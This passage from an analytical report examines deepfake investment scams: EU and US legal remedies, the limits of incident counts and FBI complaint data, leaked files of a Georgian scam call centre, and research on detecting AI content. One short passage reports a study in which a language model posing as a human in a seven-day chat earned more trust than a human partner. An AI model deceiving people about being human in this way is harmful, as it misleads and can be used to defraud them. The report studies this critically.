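An argument like Forrest's can also be made under EU law. In a 2011 case brought by the cosmetics company L'Oréal against the online marketplace eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a site can lose its protection from liability by taking an active role, for instance by optimising how sellers' offers look or promoting them. Meta's advertising tools do something similar. The argument seems at least as promising in Europe as in California, but none of the victims or impersonated politicians in these four countries is known to have tried it.

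The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create, keep a public library of advertisements and tell users who paid for each one. The European Commission's preliminary finding against Meta on 3 December 2026 concerned these wider duties. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, or about $12 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue. That is more than the $7 billion a year in Meta's internal estimate, so the EU's maximum is a much stronger threat than a single Australian penalty.

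The woman in Żurrieq would receive nothing from such a fine. Users may claim compensation if a platform's breach of the Act harmed them, but she would have to prove in court that Meta broke a particular duty and that this caused her loss. The Act does not generally require platforms to verify advertisers. It requires online marketplaces to check their traders, but this rule does not cover people who buy advertising on Facebook.

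### When a platform would have to repay a bank

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would fill part of that gap. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. The regulation has a long transition period and will not apply before late 2027, too late to cover any of the losses in these cases.

Under the agreement, anyone advertising financial services on a very large platform must show that they are licensed in the country concerned, are exempt, or are acting for someone who qualifies. The makers of the fake Abela videos would have had to forge or steal such proof. The copied company in Western Australia suggests that some scammers would manage this, but it would be harder than opening an account with an email address.

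The agreement also makes platforms liable for reported fraud. A bank that refunds a defrauded customer can recover the money from the platform if the platform knew of the fraudulent content and left it up. This gives platforms a financial reason to read reports promptly.

The platform's liability depends on the bank's, however. The new right to a refund for impersonation covers fraudsters who pretend to be the customer's own bank or payment provider, not a fake president or "financial advisor". Banks would also be liable if they lacked proper fraud controls. That rule might have helped someone like the Maltese man whose bank let €50,000 leave in two days. But if a victim approved the payments and the bank's controls were adequate, the bank may owe nothing and so have nothing to recover from Meta.

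### Would a label have helped?

The EU's only rule here that deals specifically with deepfakes is about labelling. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required anyone who makes a deepfake with AI in a professional capacity to disclose that the content is artificial. Companies that make AI generators must also put a mark that software can read in the output. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give these companies until 2 December to comply for generators already on the market.

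Giorgos Michailidis, the Cypriot digital security commissioner, expected criminals to ignore any labelling rule. He is right about the duty to disclose, because someone already committing fraud has little reason to fear a further fine for a missing label, and an honest label would reveal that the advertisement was fake.

The duty on toolmakers doesn't depend on the scammer's honesty. If a fraudster makes a fake Christodoulides with a commercial generator, the generator's maker has to add the mark, and Facebook's software could look for it before the advertisement runs. To avoid detection, the scammer would have to remove the mark or use a tool that adds none. Both are possible, especially with software that people can download and alter, but the cheapest and easiest tools would no longer be the safest for fraud.

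Honest advertisers also use AI, and Meta's own tools generate pictures for them, so a mark would not identify a scam. It would be more useful combined with other signs. If a marked video shows a finance minister's face and links to a new investment website, the platform has good reason to hold the advertisement until someone has checked it.

Labels could also do some harm. People who get used to seeing them may start to trust videos without them, including scam videos whose makers removed the mark. Platforms should therefore probably use software to detect the marks and avoid encouraging users to rely on them.

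### What each duty would have changed

| Case | Checking the advertiser first | Removing after a report | Reimbursing the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrest, Australia | Might have exposed foreign buyers using his name | Meta removed some, but more followed | Could have helped people who paid by bank |
| Cook, Western Australia | Might have stopped the video before anyone saw it | Could protect only later viewers | No known loss |
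| Cyprus | Useful only if the videos were paid advertisements | No report or removal is known | Probably the most useful to the 15 victims |
| Swedish savers | Might have kept them out of the chat groups | Too late once they had joined | Little use, since they bought real shares |
| Woman in Malta | A licence check might have blocked the first video | Could have mattered only before she clicked | €250 went by bank and €53,000 in cash |

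Forrest's experience is the best evidence against relying on removing the advertisements. He had money, lawyers and a direct contact at Meta, and the advertisements still returned for years. A newsreader in Thailand or a pensioner in Nicosia is unlikely to do better. Removal is still worth requiring, because an advertisement that stays up can deceive more people, but a video is reported only after someone has seen it.

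Of the three duties, only checking advertisers can protect the first people who see a scam ad. It would probably have a moderate effect, judging by Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore. A licence check should work better against investment offers than an identity check alone, because someone who proves their identity may still have no right to sell investments. Neither check would apply to a video that spreads as an ordinary post.

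Reimbursement helps people whom the other two duties have failed, and it can change which scams platforms and banks consider worth preventing. It works best when the money can be traced and the law treats the payment itself as the fraud. Many victims of fake trading platforms are in this position, including the Maltese man who won back part of his €70,000. Reimbursement would do very little for the Swedes who bought real shares.

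The impersonated people need a different remedy, because refunding investors doesn't repair Mellqvist's reputation and removing a video of Christodoulides doesn't compensate him. Cyprus's new law on deepfakes gives Christodoulides a right to sue over his likeness, similar to the one Forrest is using in California. Since the scammers can rarely be found, whether Forrest can hold Meta responsible instead matters a great deal to people who have been impersonated.

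## Whether the figures show fraud on an industrial scale

The Guardian's headline writers described deepfake fraud as happening on an "industrial scale". This can mean that the fraud is common, that criminals organise it like a business, or that AI has made it larger or more effective. The evidence is strongest for businesslike organisation and weakest for the effect of AI.

### What a count of incidents can show

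The AIID's numbers depend heavily on where its editors look. In the May 2026 roundup, Atherton classified 22 of 109 new incident IDs as "synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud", the largest category. He had been running concentrated searches of news from southeastern Europe, including the Balkans, and at least nine of the 22 come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Seven of the nine describe events from 2023 or 2024. Without the nine, scams would make up 13 of the other 100 IDs.

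The category is also much broader than investment fraud. At least ten of the 22 cases concern health products, such as a "miracle" cream that a fake emergency doctor and a fake journalist promoted in Albania.

In August 2026, Atherton counted 27 scams among 148 new incident IDs, or 18%, compared with 20% in May. This small fall doesn't show that scams became less common, and he warned readers not to treat such groupings as measures of how often a harm occurs. The August batch included many cases from Kosovo because he had noticed election fakes there and then searched back through the local press.

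Like the single ID for 5,000 Swedish investors, some entries in the August batch cover far more than others. In two Florida cases, scammers used AI images of missing dogs to ask the owners for vet's fees, and each case has its own ID. Incident 1486 covers a network of AI-themed investment scams across 15,500 web domains, so a count of IDs gives the whole network half the weight of the two dog cases.

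*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), an early paper on the archive's rules, explains that every entry takes up an editor's time, so the archive can either research some incidents in depth or try to list every similar one. A full list isn't feasible for scams this repetitive. A rise in incident IDs can therefore reflect more fraud, more press coverage or more hours of searching. The same applies to Mylius's finding that fraud was usually the largest category.

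An automated count has different problems. In September 2026, the OECD's news monitor listed about 17,600 AI incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AIID. One entry was a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI, which isn't a case of harm. The OECD also noted that incidents were getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news, so the direction of the trend depends on the measure.

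People who cite the archive can easily overlook these limits. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, cites the entry on the Swedish losses under a title that lacks the words "Purportedly AI-Generated".

### The FBI's count of complaints

Complaints to the police are a better guide to the scale of fraud than news reports because they don't depend on a journalist's interest. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans can report online crime, counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its figures for 2025, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the totals.

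| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| All complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| All investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Investment fraud that mentions AI | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,100 |

AI comes up in 6% of the investment complaints, and these account for about 7% of the investment losses. The losses are large, but they are not a total for deepfakes, because the FBI applies the label "AI related" to any complaint that mentions AI. The figures could include people who never saw a deepfake, such as someone who lost money on a platform that claimed to trade with AI software, or someone who suspected that a chatbot had written the scammer's messages.

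The FBI mentions fake videos of celebrities and chief executives in connection with "investment clubs", which resemble the Swedish chat groups. All investment club scams, with or without AI, led to about 1,600 complaints and $160 million in losses. Deepfakes also lead people to fake trading platforms, so the totals for deepfake scams could be higher.

The count also misses some victims. A victim who still believes the video was real has no reason to mention AI, and many victims never complain to anyone. AARP, an American organisation for older people, thinks the FBI's fraud totals are probably only a fraction of the true losses.

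The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The gap can't show that, because some of the other investment frauds presumably involved no AI. Many victims may well be unaware of AI's role, but the FBI doesn't estimate how many.

The FBI's table of AI complaints by type of crime adds up to about 13,500, which leaves almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million unassigned. The table for all internet crime also falls short, by about 240,000 complaints, so the FBI probably left some complaints without a listed type. A few of the unassigned AI complaints may concern investments.

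Nobody knows how many people fall victim to investment scams that use deepfakes, and the estimates differ widely. The question in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is how many US residents lose money to these scams each year, and the paper treats the known figures as lower bounds. Nobody can tell how many of the known complaints fit this description, according to the paper. It also gives figures of around 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025 for "pig butchering" with deepfakes, in which scammers gain a victim's trust over weeks before proposing an investment. If the 1.24 million are all US residents, they outnumber the FBI's 4,356 complaints by about 285 to one.

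Estimates of growth are no more reliable. The FBI has no AI figures for earlier years to compare with. The security industry figures in the same paper include a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres between 2024 and 2025. By the paper's own account, such figures are not directly relevant, because cloning a customer's voice to fool a call centre is a different kind of fraud from advertising a fake investment.

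*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) calls fake endorsements and impersonation of people the victim knows "widespread and growing in number", but bases this on media and official reports. Its own data included a false story that Martin Lewis had been arrested for encouraging people to use a cryptocurrency platform called Swiftgate Montark.

This kind of fraud is probably common. Thousands of Americans mention AI in complaints about investments, and the archive has cases from countries as small as Malta and Kosovo. It is still unclear how common the fraud is or how fast it is growing.

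### Inside a call centre in Georgia

In March 2025, reporters published findings from the leaked files of a fraudulent call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia. The Swedish broadcaster SVT and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, had shared the files with other media. From May 2022, 85 callers and support staff in three offices took about $35 million from at least 6,179 people, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes, cash and crypto* (2025). That is an average of about $5,700 per person. The files include payroll records, training manuals and more than a million recorded calls, so the reporters did not have to rely on victims' memories.

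Affiliate marketers working for other businesses placed the advertisements. The call centre paid them a commission of between $500 and $1,750 for each person who made a first deposit, with the highest rates for people in rich countries such as Britain and Canada. One advertisement used a false news article that linked to a deepfake of the British broadcaster Ben Fogle. A franchise manager whom The Guardian calls Mark watched it, paid £250 and lost £27,000 within a month.

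Qurium (2025), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, analysed the marketing records of a second, larger network in the same leak. Of the people who signed up, 7% went on to pay. The marketers received a commission of roughly $1,000 for each person who paid, which is much more than the deposit.

If 100 people leave their phone numbers and seven of them each pay $250, the network takes in $1,750. The marketer charges about $7,000, so the network loses about $5,250 before paying wages.

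This helps to explain why the callers in Cyprus and Malta pressed so hard after the first €250. If they paid similar commissions, they would have lost money on a victim who stopped there. According to Qurium's *Scam Empire*, the larger network took $247 million from 27,000 victims between 2021 and 2024. That is an average of about $9,100 each, and at that rate the seven victims would eventually bring in $64,000. A commission of $1,000 is about 11% of that average, which fits Qurium's separate finding that marketing cost at least 10% of the takings.

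In Tbilisi, newer recruits handled the first deposits and then passed the victims to experienced "retention" agents. One team of seven had a target of $420,000 for February 2024, and the best agents could win Rolex watches. One victim, a former employee of the London Stock Exchange, spent more than 135 hours on the phone with the callers and lost £162,000.

The scammers also helped victims get payments past their banks. When Revolut and HSBC blocked Mark's transfers, his "adviser" suggested opening an account at Chase, and that worked. Another caller told a 74-year-old former doctor to tell her bank that she was in a shop buying clothes. She sent £10,000 to a Birmingham company that claimed to sell clothes. The Guardian's checks suggest that it was a shell company, existing mainly on paper, and that an unknown third party was laundering the money as a service.

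Victims' accounts support the leaked records. Reporters contacted 182 people whom the two networks had listed as investors, and 166 said they had been scammed, according to Which?'s *Scam Empire*.

The AIID lists the Georgian case as Incident 962, under a title that mentions "AI-Driven Scripts". The Guardian's article describes deepfake advertisements and human callers but no such scripts. Atherton did not cite this entry in February 2026, although it is far better evidence for his "industrial fraud stack" than the incidents he listed.

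### The €700 million network

In October and November 2025, Europol and Eurojust coordinated police raids, arrests and seizures in eight countries, including Cyprus and Malta, against a network with the same division of labour. According to *Cryptocurrency Fraud Infrastructure Dismantled* (Riehle, 2026), police targeted the fake investment platforms and the call centres behind them, the bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets that hid the money's origin, and the marketing companies whose social media campaigns used impersonation and deepfakes to find victims.

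More than €700 million passed through the network, but nobody has published how much of it came from people who saw a deepfake. Eurojust's *Decisive actions against cryptocurrency scammers earning over EUR 600 million* (2025), an account of the October raids, lists social media advertisements, cold calls, fake news articles and fake celebrity testimonials, but does not mention deepfakes. Reports of the whole operation do mention them, including teiss' *European law enforcement dismantles multibillion euro crypto fraud network after coordinated raids*, whose headline also overstates the sum.

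The October raids led to nine arrests on suspicion of money laundering. Police seized €800,000 in bank accounts, €415,000 in cryptocurrency and €300,000 in cash. Together, these sums are about 0.25% of the €600 million that Eurojust says the suspects laundered, so even a successful operation may return very little to victims.

Maltese police took part in this operation, and the courier case involving the fake Robert Abela may be part of it. No other link between these networks and the politicians' videos in Atherton's list is known. The leak and the raids show how such businesses work, but the people behind the Roger Cook advertisement may have worked in a much smaller group.

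Some such businesses differ from the one in Tbilisi. The European Commission's *International investigation supported by Europol and Eurojust dismantles online fraud criminal network* (July 2026) described call centres in Albania that closely resembled legitimate companies and caused at least €50 million in losses through telephone fraud. The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficking victims as forced labour. Some criminals may also be buying AI tools from suppliers. In one incident that Atherton added in the summer of 2026, scam networks with $75 million in proceeds reportedly used a purportedly AI-powered platform.

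### Whether AI made the difference

Fraud was organised this way before deepfakes were cheap to make. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center*, about an earlier leak, describes Facebook advertisements that promised remarkable returns and led people to a call centre. OCCRP called the operation "an old-fashioned boiler-room scam" that used social media to reach people worldwide. A boiler room is an office where callers pressure people into worthless investments.

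Victims' accounts are the most direct evidence that deepfakes make the scams more persuasive. The Guardian reports that people who lost money to the Georgian call centre frequently gave the deepfakes as their reason for going ahead, though it does not say how many did. Their explanation deserves some weight because they had seen the videos and paid. But Mark saw a false news article as well as a video, so the effects of the two are as hard to separate in his case as on the NethertoxAGENT pages in Malta.

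OECD's *Georgia-Based AI Deepfake Scam Defrauds €33 Million* groups 13 news articles about the case, and several of its machine-written labels describe the AI's role as "pivotal". The labels are based on what the articles say about deepfakes and don't measure how many people would have paid without the deepfakes.

Research on detection supports part of the case. Cooke, Edwards and colleagues titled their 2025 paper on how well people recognise AI-generated content "As Good as a Coin Toss"; *What I See is What I Hear* cites it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) discusses earlier research which found that people also tend to overestimate their ability to spot manipulated media. If so, the advice to look for odd hands and lips may make some viewers too confident.

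The experiment in *Can You Tell It's AI?* comes closer to a real scam than most detection tests. Participants hear the same phone-scam scripts from human speakers and AI voices, some with added urgency, pauses or hesitations. They judge whether each voice is human and rate how sure they are. The experiment can show whether people mistake an AI voice for a human one, but not whether they would send money. People can believe a video of the president is real without wanting to invest, and they can pay after seeing only a photograph.

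*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) measures trust, which is closer to what a scammer needs. After seven days of exchanging messages with a human and with a language model posing as a human, participants trusted the model significantly more. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this mostly to hindsight, since participants reinterpreted oddities they had earlier overlooked or explained away.

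This was a small study of text chat, so it is not evidence about fake endorsements, but it suggests AI could matter more after a victim clicks on an ad than before. The Tbilisi call centre paid people to spend hours at a time befriending victims. If a language model can do some of that work, a network could keep many more victims in conversation without hiring more staff.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a deepfake endorsement on how many people respond or pay, and neither do the FBI's averages. Investment complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for the rest. Deepfakes might make victims pay more, but people with large losses may also investigate more thoroughly and be more likely to find out that AI was involved.

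Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 and losses by 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. This might happen if cheap deepfakes were drawing in more people, some of whom had less to lose, but the figures would look the same if people with small losses had become more likely to report them.

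The better argument for an effect is that deepfakes make it cheaper to adapt a scam to each country. In May, Atherton pointed out that scammers can reuse a template across borders but often need to add a person or institution that local people trust. A cheap deepfake can meet that need even for an audience as small as Guernsey's. But scammers could already put a local politician's photograph next to an invented quotation, so the advantage may be smaller than it seems.

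Researchers could test the effect of deepfakes directly by showing similar groups of people the same offer with a deepfake video, a still photograph or a false news article, then comparing how many tried to invest. They could do this ethically by telling participants the truth before any money moved. Scammers may already have much of the answer, because their marketers track who signs up and pays. Qurium's 7% figure comes from such records, but it covers all the advertisements, whether or not they contained a deepfake.
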